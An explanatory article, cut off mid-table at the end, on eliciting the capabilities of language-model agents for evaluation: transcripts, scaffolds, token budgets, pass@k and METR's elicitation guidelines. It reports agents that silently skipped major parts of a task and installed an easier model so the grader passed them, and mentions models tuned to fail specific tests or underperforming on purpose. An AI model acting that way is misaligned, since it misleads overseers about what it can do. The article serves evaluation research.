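# Example transcripts as a way to elicit the capabilities of language-model agents, and how evaluators practise elicitation

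## What are capability elicitation and evaluation transcripts?

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers run these tests on language models, partly to compare products and partly to learn whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network. The result depends on the instructions, tools and computing budget as well as on the model, so a model that fails a task under one set-up may solve it under another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines capabilities as the tasks that a person or system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions".

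Capability elicitation is the search for conditions that bring out a trained model's best performance. The techniques in the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model debate each other. Another technique is to show the model a transcript, the full record of an earlier attempt at a task by an expert or another AI system, so that it can learn from the example.

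### Models, agents and scaffolds

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. This stage, called pre-training, is the most expensive, and it produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may add five more questions, because its training data also contains lists of questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and uses tools. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

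An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses actions and reads their results. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called a scaffold, sends it the instructions and a description of the tools, picks out the command in its reply, runs that command on a computer (normally one with restricted access to the outside world), and sends the text back with the output added for the next step. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, therefore treats an agent's score as a result of the scaffold and the model together. *DCAS* (2026) tested coding agents under several scaffolds, and every model that the researchers had given extra training did worse under at least one scaffold other than the one used in that training. The paper considers the statement "model X achieves Y%" incomplete unless it names the scaffold.

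The context window and the token budget limit how long an agent can work. The context window is the amount of text the model can take in at one step, counted in tokens (words or fragments of words). The token budget is the total number of tokens the agent may read and write over the whole attempt. In a set of hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an attempt ended when the agent submitted the correct answer, when its text exceeded the context window, or when it had used 2.5 million tokens. Anything an evaluator adds to the prompt, including a long example, leaves less room for the agent's own work.

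Adding examples to a prompt can be worth the space they take up because of in-context learning, in which a model changes its behaviour in response to examples in its prompt. If the prompt contains three English words, each with its French translation, and then a fourth English word, the model will probably give the French for it. The model's weights don't change, and the effect ends when the examples are removed.

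### The parts and uses of a transcript

The invented transcript below records an agent's attempt at a small programming task. The instruction is: "The program report.py should print the sum of the amounts in sales.csv, but it crashes. Repair it, then submit."

| Step | Reasoning | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I should see which files are here. | `ls` | `report.py  sales.csv` |
| 2 | I will reproduce the crash. | `python report.py` | `ValueError: could not convert string to float: '1,250'` |
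| 3 | One amount contains a comma. I will remove commas before the conversion. | `sed -i "s/float(x)/float(x.replace(',', ''))/" report.py` | (no output) |
| 4 | I will check the repair before I submit. | `python report.py` | `Total: 8430.0` |
| 5 | The program runs and the total is plausible. | `submit` | The attempt ends. |

The instruction and the five steps make up the transcript, which many papers call a trajectory or a trace. Each step consists of the model's reasoning, the action it chose and the result the scaffold returned, which some researchers call an observation. Real transcripts are much longer. Most from the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests had between 100 and 800 messages. The scaffold in those tests left the model's hidden reasoning out of the text it sent back to the model at each step, so someone reading such a transcript may see more than the agent saw.

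The most basic thing an evaluator does with a transcript is score it. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the attempt succeeded. The grader often needs to check more than the transcript. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome that matters is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. In the invented task, a careful grader would run the repaired program on new data.

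A transcript can also help explain why an attempt succeeded or failed. The UK AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine models on 71 hacking tasks and found that about 30% of one model's transcripts were some 800 messages long. In those, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". Judged by its pass rate alone, the model would have seemed to lack skill. The reviewers could not say whether it could solve tasks it had never attempted.

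The transcript's most relevant use for elicitation is as an example in the prompt of an agent that faces a different task. If the new task involves a program that misreads dates, the repair to report.py will not solve it, but the agent may copy the habits of reproducing the error first and checking the repair before submission. If the new task instead involved another file with commas in its amounts, step 3 would give the agent the answer.

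Finally, an evaluator can cut a transcript off, say after step 2, and have the model continue it from step 3. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with base models in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*. Base models often produce malformed steps in ordinary scaffolds because those scaffolds rely on chat formats the models were never taught. The partial transcripts came from an instruction-following model's attempt at the task being tested, whereas an example transcript normally shows a different task from start to finish.

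### Score, capability and elicitation gap

Let S(m, e, B, T) be the score of model m under elicitation e, with budget B, on a set of tasks T. Elicitation is everything the evaluator arranges around the model: the prompt, examples, tools, scaffold and any additional training. If each attempt at a task either succeeds or fails, S is the chance of success on a single attempt, averaged over the tasks in T.

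The model's capability is the highest score that any elicitation within a stated range E would reach, and the elicitation gap of a test that used elicitation e₀ is the distance between that maximum and the test's own score:

Capability(m, E, B, T) = max S(m, e, B, T), over all e in E

Gap(e₀) = Capability(m, E, B, T) − S(m, e₀, B, T)

The range E needs a boundary because a detailed enough prompt can give a model an ability it lacked. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that can add and learns to multiply from a prompt that explains and demonstrates multiplication as a series of additions. It is unclear whether such a prompt reveals an ability or creates one, and an evaluator may credit the model with a skill it learned from the prompt. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) distinguishes between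 an open instruction, which tests whether an agent can discover a method, and a detailed pipeline with examples, which tests whether it can execute and adapt one. Scores from these two kinds of test are not comparable.

METR (2024), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, wrote elicitation guidelines that aim at the capabilities someone could probably reach with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". Evaluators will disagree about how much is plausible, which is a good reason to report the range of enhancement considered along with the score. *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls a capability claim that doesn't state how the capability was elicited "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

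### Why a score is a lower bound

Capability(m, E, B, T) is the maximum score over all elicitations in E, so the score measured with any one of them is a lower bound on capability: S(m, e₀, B, T) ≤ Capability(m, E, B, T). A success therefore shows that the model can do the task, but a model that fails with e₀ may still succeed with another elicitation. *ReCreate* (2026), for instance, tested one model under five scaffolds on a set of software faults. The best scaffold solved 147 of them, and the five together solved 184. Some of that difference may be luck, since five attempts under one scaffold would also solve more in total than a single attempt.

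Lower bounds can be tight or loose, which complicates comparisons between models. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR treats its measurements of time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete) as lower bounds. The team spent two to three engineer-weeks on the scaffolds for two of its models and less on the others. If one model scores 40% after extensive preparation and another scores 35% after little, the second could still be more capable.

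The inequality applies to the true score on the chosen tasks. A published score can serve as a lower bound on a real ability only if three conditions hold.

The tasks must be valid, meaning that success on them requires the ability being tested. A model trained on the answers can score well without that ability. New test tasks may still closely resemble the training tasks, which *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) names as one way benchmarks overestimate what models can do elsewhere. Faulty tasks can also lower a score. Anthropic's engineers advise that when a leading model fails a task in all of 100 trials, the task is usually broken. The score is then still a correct lower bound on the model's ability, but evaluators learn little from it.

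A grader that accepts wrong solutions inflates the score, and so does an evaluator who is too forgiving. METR's procedure lets evaluators correct failures caused by the set-up, and METR acknowledges that the result will overstate the model's capability if evaluators mistake a genuine failure for one of these.

Sampling noise must also be small. METR (2024) reports in its example evaluation protocol that repeated runs of identical agents on identical prompts vary widely, even at the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's output. A lucky set of runs can therefore exceed the true score. This is more likely when an evaluator tries many prompts and reports the best result. Among twenty equally good prompts, one will score highest by chance, and its score will be higher than it would be on a second try. Evaluators guard against this by choosing the elicitation method on a development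 set of tasks and reporting the score on a separate test set.

Noise also limits what a run of failures can prove. If an agent's true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays above 5% until p reaches roughly 3/n. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies this rule to 128 attempts without a success, where the true rate could still be about 3/128, or 2.3%. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would produce around 23 successes on average.

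### Repeated attempts and pass@k

Because attackers and ordinary users can try more than once, evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The direct method is to make k attempts and see whether any works, but the answer varies a good deal from one batch to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead make a larger number of attempts n, count the successes c, and calculate

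pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k attempts that contain only failures. With 10 attempts, 2 successes and k = 3, there are C(10, 3) = 120 possible batches, of which C(8, 3) = 56 contain no success, so pass@3 = 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The score for a whole evaluation is the average over its tasks.

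A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, gives 49% in the same example. Chen and colleagues reject it as biased. Its estimates are too low on average because it treats the observed success rate as exact.

Pass@k is a realistic measure only when someone can recognise the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, an early code-writing model, on 164 short programming problems. It solved 37.7% of them with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when the problem's own tests were used to pick out a working program, but only 44.5% when the program chosen was the one to which the model assigned the highest average probability. A hacker can see at once whether a break-in has worked, so the higher kind of figure is relevant to hacking. For a business that needs an agent to work every time, the relevant measure is the proportion of tasks solved in all k attempts. In tests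 by Qin and colleagues, one base model solved 24.2% of a set of software tasks at least once in eight runs, but none of them in all eight.

### Why evaluators want the upper end

Safety evaluators have to anticipate what other people will get a model to do, and some of those people will try harder than the evaluators did. METR gives three reasons for measuring capability with some enhancement. First, somebody may modify the model, e.g. after stealing its weights or after its developer has published them. Second, even if nobody can modify it, many users of a widely available model will try different prompts and tools, and one of them may find what the evaluators missed. Third, a developer could adjust a model so that it fails the specific tasks in a test but keeps most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes that harder to get away with. In a related document, METR (2024) adds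 that the developer may make its own improvements before the next round of testing, and recommends adding a safety margin to the measured score to allow for improvements by the developer and by outsiders.

This purpose is in some tension with the lower-bound argument. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how badly a model could behave in a given deployment, but a test by itself gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. Elicitation has to close the gap between the two. If the evaluator's team is at least as skilled and well equipped as the people it stands in for, those people are unlikely to get more out of the model than the team did. The UK AI Security Institute likewise relates its elicitation to the technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power of different kinds of attacker,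 which amounts to choosing the range E and the budget B with a particular attacker in mind. Redwood Research considers a team of 100 full-time contractors a sound substitute for lone terrorists, but the same team could not stand in for everyone who would work on a model with published weights.

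## How far below a model's real ability can an evaluation score fall?

No evaluator can try every prompt, tool and scaffold in a stated range, so nobody can measure the elicitation gap in full. Researchers can measure part of it by testing one model on the same tasks under a weaker elicitation e₀ and a stronger one e₁. Both scores are lower bounds on capability, so

Gap(e₀) ≥ S(m, e₁, B, T) − S(m, e₀, B, T)

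and any real gain between the two tests is a minimum for the gap in the weaker one. The gains that researchers published between 2023 and 2026 run from almost nothing to more than 25 percentage points. They depend on the model, on the tasks, and on whether the researchers changed the post-training, the scaffold, the prompt or the token budget.

### Post-training and scaffolds in 2024

In March 2024 METR published an experiment that compared how much the developer and the evaluator each contribute to an agent's score. The agents attempted 195 tasks in 12 groups, in which they had to repair faulty servers, build small web services, copy simple games, answer hard science questions with web access, and estimate quantities without it. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop its own agents. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point the agents' scores had stopped rising.

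The weakest agent combined the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with a simple scaffold that could run commands and Python code. Its prompt included a short demonstration of how an agent behaves. The agent succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The same scaffold reached 30% with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had post-trained.

METR then tried to raise the score further by adopting OpenAI's chat format, adding tools for editing files, browsing and viewing images, and reworking the prompts. In the last version, the agent generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one that a reward model rated highest. METR had trained the reward model to predict human judgements, using 8,947 human ratings of actions. The final agent succeeded on 38% of the tasks. The increase from 30% was not statistically significant, and each score had a margin of error of about 6 points.

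OpenAI's post-training added about 26 points, roughly as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 added with METR's best scaffold. METR's own work added at most 8 points. METR concluded that evaluators should train a model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before testing it. It concluded more tentatively that once a developer has done this competently, further large gains are hard to get.

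Both conclusions have weak points. METR spent only a day or two on the prompt for the base model, and a better one might have narrowed the 26-point gap (later researchers got more from base models by having them continue partial transcripts). For some groups of tasks, METR first checked that an agent built on a newer model could solve at least one, which favours tasks on which agents of that period would differ. Other choices probably led METR to underestimate the gains. It could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, and it never trained the agent on human demonstrations. The tasks were also mostly ordinary, and METR suspected that more easy improvements might remain on dangerous tasks, which OpenAI was less likely to have trained for.

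A scaffold can also lower a score. METR ran the same GPT-4 model in two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain library, and the model did noticeably worse in both than in METR's simplest scaffold.

Six months later, the scaffold mattered much more when METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. METR had about a week with the finished version before testing ended on 9 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, o1-preview scored below existing public models in METR's simple scaffold. It struggled to use tools and respond to feedback from the computer, although it wrote good code in a single step and made sensible plans. METR adapted the scaffold to these strengths by having o1-preview advise other models and having the agent choose among several options at each step. The resulting agent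 did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model METR had tested, did in the baseline scaffold.

The adapted agent's score partly reflects the abilities of the other models that acted on o1-preview's advice. Still, the same changes had smaller and mixed effects when METR applied them to other models, so much of the original deficit came from a poor match between o1-preview and the scaffold. Only a small proportion of the remaining failures looked like fundamental limits of the model, and METR reported that it could not confidently put an upper bound on what o1-preview could do.

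The system card also shows that late changes to a model can change its score a lot. OpenAI gave o1-preview 12 attempts at each hacking challenge in a set written for high-school students. A near-final version solved 26.7% of the challenges, and the final version solved 43.0%.

### Gains expressed as training compute

Percentage points are hard to compare across tests, since 10 points on a mathematics test may represent a larger improvement than 10 points on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that developers train a model with computing power C and then improve it with some technique. If a model without the technique would need computing power C′ to reach the same score, then

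compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Toolformer is a small language model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much computing power to train, so the tools improved Toolformer by as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have. This is a lower bound because Toolformer might also match a model trained with more compute than GPT-3.

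Most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain above 5. Including a few solved examples in the prompt gave a gain of more than 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, but less on other tests. Asking a model to reason step by step gave more than 9 on many tests. An agent scaffold with a search procedure gave more than 10 on the programming problems that Chen and colleagues introduced. When a technique needed fine-tuning, this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Some techniques added nothing to the cost of running the model, while others multiplied it by 100 or more.

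These figures explain why Davidson and colleagues, like METR, recommend a safety margin, but they are weaker evidence of how large the gap is for any particular model. The researchers ran no experiments and express low confidence in each individual estimate. They took their data largely from papers that introduced the techniques, which tend to feature tests on which the techniques work. A gain of 20 on arithmetic also doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the computing power. Some of the techniques have since become part of ordinary training. Models such as o1-preview reason step by step without being told to, so users gain less by asking for it.

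### Scaffolds for more recent models

As models improve, the choice of scaffold seems to matter less on standard software tasks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects success rates on software repairs that ranged across scaffolds from 33.6% to 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 73.2% to 77.6% with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The second range mixes two models, so the scaffolds may account for less than 4.4 points of difference. However, scores near the top of a scale have less room to differ. The survey also finds that a scaffold's complexity does not predict how well it works.

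METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR normally measures time horizons with two general-purpose scaffolds. Sceptics had suggested that commercial products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex would do much better because their developers had put so much work into them. METR (2026) tested this directly in February.

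ReAct, the simpler of METR's two scaffolds, is little more than the basic agent loop. In Triframe, which METR originally developed for o1-preview, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals. For METR, Nikola Jurkovic compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct with the same model in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe with GPT-5 in Codex.

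Jurkovic then resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Opus 4.5 initially had 8 million tokens per attempt. Jurkovic repeated its Claude Code runs with 32 million in case that scaffold needed more, but the time horizon barely changed.

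One reason the commercial scaffolds had no clear advantage may be that their developers built them for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. In the transcripts, GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its plan to the last step, found that the solution was poor and submitted it anyway.

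Jurkovic's result doesn't rule out a moderate difference. He thought small changes to the two products, such as a prompt that discouraged the agent from giving up early, might improve them somewhat. The scoring program had also rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and he corrected those scores by hand.

### Larger token budgets

The largest recent gains on standard tests have come from letting agents work for longer. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a security company, reported on hacking tasks in which agents could use many more tokens than usual. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI set a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, 20 times the 2.5 million in its earlier tests. About 8% of the tasks were solved at least once within 50 million tokens but never within 10 million. Models released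 from November 2025 onwards made better use of the extra tokens than older ones.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its illustration, a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of the 4.6 doublings. The next 5.4 points would require 100 million tokens and the 5.4 after that 200 million, so complete elicitation soon becomes expensive. But at 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost only around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. A determined attacker could easily afford that, while an evaluator who repeats many tasks with many models would pay more in total.

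*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to other subjects. The team, mostly from AISI, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. All the models used the same simple scaffold and made ten attempts at each task. When an attempt came close to filling the context window, the scaffold replaced its earlier steps with a summary (compaction). The agents could submit more than one answer. In half of the attempts they were told whether each answer was correct, and in the other half they were told only that it had been saved.

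The table gives the average gain over the usual budget for each benchmark. Where published evaluations use a range of budgets, the researchers measured the gain from the top of the range.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
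| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their typical token budgets are already large. The low end is about 930,000 tokens for TerminalBench and about 470,000 for SWE-Bench Pro. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the improvement on software tasks at about 25% when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Performance on HealthBench hardly changed even though its usual budget is tiny. The FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems.

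Letting agents submit more answers also raised their scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions with a correct answer rose by 25.2 percentage points between the first submission and the last when agents learned whether their answers were right, and by 9.3 points when they did not. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submitted answer was correct, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. On most benchmarks, scores were lower when the researchers counted only the first or the last answer. Part of the gain therefore requires someone who can recognise a correct answer, as with pass@k.

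An agent's score also depends on how its budget is divided. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long attempt succeeded 41.7% of the time, while ten short attempts with the same total budget produced at least one success 60.6% of the time. On FrontierMath the figures were 62.5% and 65.3%, and three of the newest models did slightly worse with the ten short attempts. A difficult proof may need more than a tenth of the token budget.

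In hacking, token budgets also affect estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI calculated 80% time horizons for its hacking tasks, meaning the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. The best models had a time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Across models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

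A fixed budget has this effect because long tasks run out of tokens first. AISI compared the smallest number of tokens with which any agent had solved a task with the time a skilled person would need. Across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks, the relation was roughly

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens, though individual tasks vary a good deal around this trend. One of AISI's tests, a simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert around 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. If AISI had capped every attempt at 2.5 million tokens, it would have recorded only failures on this test.

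### Agents that stop before their budget runs out

An agent may stop long before it reaches its token budget, so *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) reports the tokens that agents actually used alongside their scores. If an agent stops that early, a larger budget won't help, and the evaluator has to change how the agent works.

In June 2026 researchers tried this on an optimisation task in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to discover what kind of poem a hidden judge preferred. Claude wrote instructions for a smaller model to produce the poems, drew on a fixed allowance to get the judge's scores, and then revised the instructions. When the researchers raised the allowance, Claude requested more scores but left a growing share of the allowance unused.

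Two changes together roughly doubled the final result at every size of allowance. The first added a few sentences to the prompt saying that the task was learnable and that near-perfect results were possible, along with general advice on how to search. The second was a scaffold that ended the agent's session whenever it submitted, then started a new agent in the same workspace with a summary from the previous one. Telling GPT-5.5 only that the task was learnable raised its score from 0.133 to 0.412 on the researchers' scale.

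Cruder methods worked badly. In one version, the scaffold answered every submission with an instruction to work harder. In 13 of 15 such runs, the agent said it had run out of options, with more than half of its allowance left on average. In another, the agent had to spend 95% of its allowance before it could finish, and it bought large batches of scores for old instructions to reach the threshold.

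The prompt that worked best contained real information, because the researchers knew that a near-perfect result was possible. An evaluator who doesn't know whether a task has a solution could not honestly make the same claim, although an attacker might make it anyway. The experiments covered only one kind of task, but they show that an agent can stop early for reasons that have little to do with its skill. Such an agent isn't necessarily underperforming on purpose, which is a separate problem for evaluators.

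### Why the measurements differ

Different starting points explain much of the disagreement. Developers now do a large part of the elicitation themselves by training models to use tools, recover from errors and reason at length, particularly on software. An outsider who changes the scaffold on a software test is therefore often adding something the model has already learned. That would explain why METR's improvements in 2024 added so much less than OpenAI's post-training, and why Claude Code did no better than a plain loop in 2026. It also fits the case of o1-preview, a new kind of model in a scaffold that suited older ones, where modest changes made a large difference.

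No amount of training lets an agent finish a ten-hour task on the token budget of a ten-minute one. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help when a task gives the agent something useful to do with them, such as running code, testing an attack or revising a failed attempt. Hacking tasks offer many such opportunities. In their version of HealthBench, the agent had no tools and no way to test its advice, so extra tokens helped little. They add that the grader or their choice of scaffold might also explain the weak result.

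Jurkovic found that four times the budget barely changed the time horizon of Opus 4.5, which is compatible with AISI's sevenfold increase if most of METR's tasks needed less than 8 million tokens and many of AISI's needed more. He raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, so he started at more than three times AISI's lower limit. He also used software tasks, and AISI cites METR's results as a sign that its own findings may not hold for all software engineering.

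There is less evidence on unfamiliar tasks. The poem experiments and METR's suspicion about dangerous tasks both suggest larger gaps where developers have trained less, and those may be the tasks that safety evaluators care about most. But no published experiment has varied post-training, scaffold, prompt and budget on the same model and the same tasks, so we can't say how much each contributes in general. Adding the separate gains together would be a mistake, because some depend on each other. Without compaction, for example, an agent could not use 50 million tokens. An evaluator who tries a different scaffold and sees no improvement may still be missing a large gain from a bigger budget.

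### Scores that are too high

Evaluation scores can also overstate what a model can do for its users. In March, METR (2026) examined this with SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming agents. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the benchmark consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular collections of Python code. An agent passes if its change satisfies automated tests. In real projects, a maintainer reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the shared code.

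METR hired four maintainers from three of the twelve projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. To see how strict the reviewers were, METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know who had written which change. They accepted 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%.

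Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below benchmark scores, or 35 points without the correction. Models also seemed to improve more slowly over time when judged by the maintainers, but that result was weak and largely disappeared when METR considered only the best models of each period.

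The maintainers' reasons have different consequences for a capability claim. Some changes did not solve the reported problem or broke other parts of the program, so the benchmark had counted failures as successes. Other changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The agents that wrote them had the skill the benchmark was meant to test, but it would be wrong to read the score as the share of changes a project could use.

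METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had one attempt and no reviewer comments, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks that better prompts and more elicitation could remove many of the code quality problems. A benchmark score can therefore overestimate how useful an agent is today and still underestimate what the same model could achieve with better preparation.

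Automated tests can also err by rejecting solutions that work. OpenAI found that tests taken from real software projects can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. This was rare in METR's sample. The maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 of the bugs and found only one bug for which the tests had rejected a valid repair.

Evaluators can catch inflated scores by reading the transcripts of attempts graded as passes. When OpenAI tested o1-preview and o1-mini on tasks such as setting up the language model Mistral 7B on a computer, the automated grader occasionally recorded a pass. OpenAI inspected every passing transcript and found that the agents had left out major parts of the work without saying so. In several attempts, the agent had installed an easier model instead of Mistral 7B. OpenAI counted none of the passes as successes.

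## What do METR's elicitation guidelines ask of an evaluator?

Reading transcripts can lower a score, as when OpenAI's staff found passes that should have been failures, but it can also raise one, because some failures may reveal little about the model's ability. METR's elicitation guidelines of March 2024 set out a procedure for such failures. The evaluator gives the model some basic preparation, runs it on a set of tasks, reads the transcripts of the failed runs, and decides which failures somebody could easily have prevented. Those failures do not count against the model. The result is an estimate of the score the model would reach with a moderate amount of further elicitation, obtained without doing all of that work.

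METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It based the procedure on its experience of testing models, and nobody had yet used it to run a full evaluation. METR also hadn't run experiments to check whether its classes of failure are distinct or respond to further work as it expected.

### Basic preparation

The evaluator first makes sure that the model can act as an agent. METR asks for at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and pursuing a goal. The scaffold must let the model reason before it acts, run commands and see their output, and keep track of a task that is too long for its context window. METR offered some simple agents as a starting point but expected AI developers to have much better ones.

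A new model should not be noticeably worse than older ones at basic tasks such as following the format its tools require. If it is, the preparation is probably at fault. This check is meant to catch results like the first ones for o1-preview in METR's simple scaffold. When several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the evaluator should use the one that scores highest, or test a few and explain why those were the most likely to do well.

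### Three classes of failure

After this preparation the agent will still fail some tasks. METR sorts the causes into three classes.

| Class | Definition | Examples | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious failure | Unrelated to underlying ability; a small fix removes it and works for nearly all tasks | The scaffold cuts off the instructions; the agent refuses on ethical grounds; it submits an unchecked answer with plenty of tokens left | Correct it |
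| Real failure | No obvious fix, and no way to tell whether more elicitation would help | The agent reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept; it struggles to use information from earlier in the run | Let it stand |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for this task but may do harm on others | The agent checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens; it uses one tool too often | Correct it or let it stand, according to a choice made on the development set |

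Failures caused by bugs are always spurious, whether the bug is in the scaffold, the task or the computers that run the test. Some bugs are hard to notice. For example, the people who first tried a task may have relied on a clue that the agent can't see, or a website may block the agent for behaving like a bot.

Bad habits are harder to classify, and METR gives three signs that a habit is spurious: an attentive person without expert knowledge can spot and correct it, a model such as GPT-4 can learn to recognise it accurately, and it recurs, mostly in the same direction. An agent that always underestimates the difficulty of tasks has a consistent bias, which a sentence in the prompt might correct. If the agent sometimes overestimates the difficulty and sometimes underestimates it, no such sentence will help, because the agent lacks judgement.

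Giving up too soon can therefore be either a spurious failure or a tradeoff, depending on what the agent gives up. Abandoning the whole task with most of the budget left is a spurious failure. Dropping one approach too soon is a tradeoff, because an agent told to persist may spend its budget on an approach that will never work. Even the spurious failure can be hard to fix. In the poem experiments, a plain instruction to work harder did little.

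### Work on the development set

The evaluator improves the agent on the development set in rounds, starting each round with the most important causes of failure. The evaluator repairs the spurious ones and tries to remove the others by training the model or improving the scaffold. The evaluator can also patch a failure, which means correcting it by hand in the individual run and letting the agent continue. An evaluator who patches a type of failure on the development set must patch it on the test set too.

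The rounds end when the evaluator has corrected all spurious failures and has addressed either every major type of failure or, if new types keep appearing, the five most important causes. Without the second option, the work might never end, because each repair lets the agent get further into a task and fail in a new way.

METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-4o shows roughly how much a limit of five covers. It sorts the decisive mistakes in 152 failed runs into seventeen types. The five most common were bad reasoning (43 runs), a bad plan (25), submitting too early (18), bad code (15) and misreading the result of an action (12), which together account for 74% of the failures. But "bad reasoning" is so broad that an evaluator could address it in some way and leave most of the problem in place. The guidelines require only a serious attempt to address real failures.

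### Corrections on the test set

On the test set, the evaluator stops making general improvements to the agent and deals with individual runs. If a failure is spurious, METR allows the evaluator to fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the failure and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. The same remedies apply to any other type of failure that the evaluator decided to patch during development, and all remaining failures are scored as failures.

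METR's guidelines are slightly inconsistent about whether an evaluator may correct real failures on the test set. The summary rules this out, but the list of steps allows it if the evaluator had already decided to do so on the development set. The stricter reading is safer for measuring what the model can do without help.

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent ten test tasks, one run each. The agent solves four, for a score of 40%. The table shows what happens to the six failed runs.

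| Run | What went wrong | Class | Treatment | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A bug in the scaffold cut off the last line of the instructions | Spurious | Fix the bug and rerun | Success |
| 2 | The agent refused to test the security of a practice server | Spurious | Replace the refusal with a first attempt and continue | Failure: the agent misunderstood the server's encryption |
| 3 | The agent saved the correct answer, then waited for approval from a user who did not exist | Spurious | Count as a success | Success |
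| 4 | The agent chose the wrong statistical test | Real | None | Failure |
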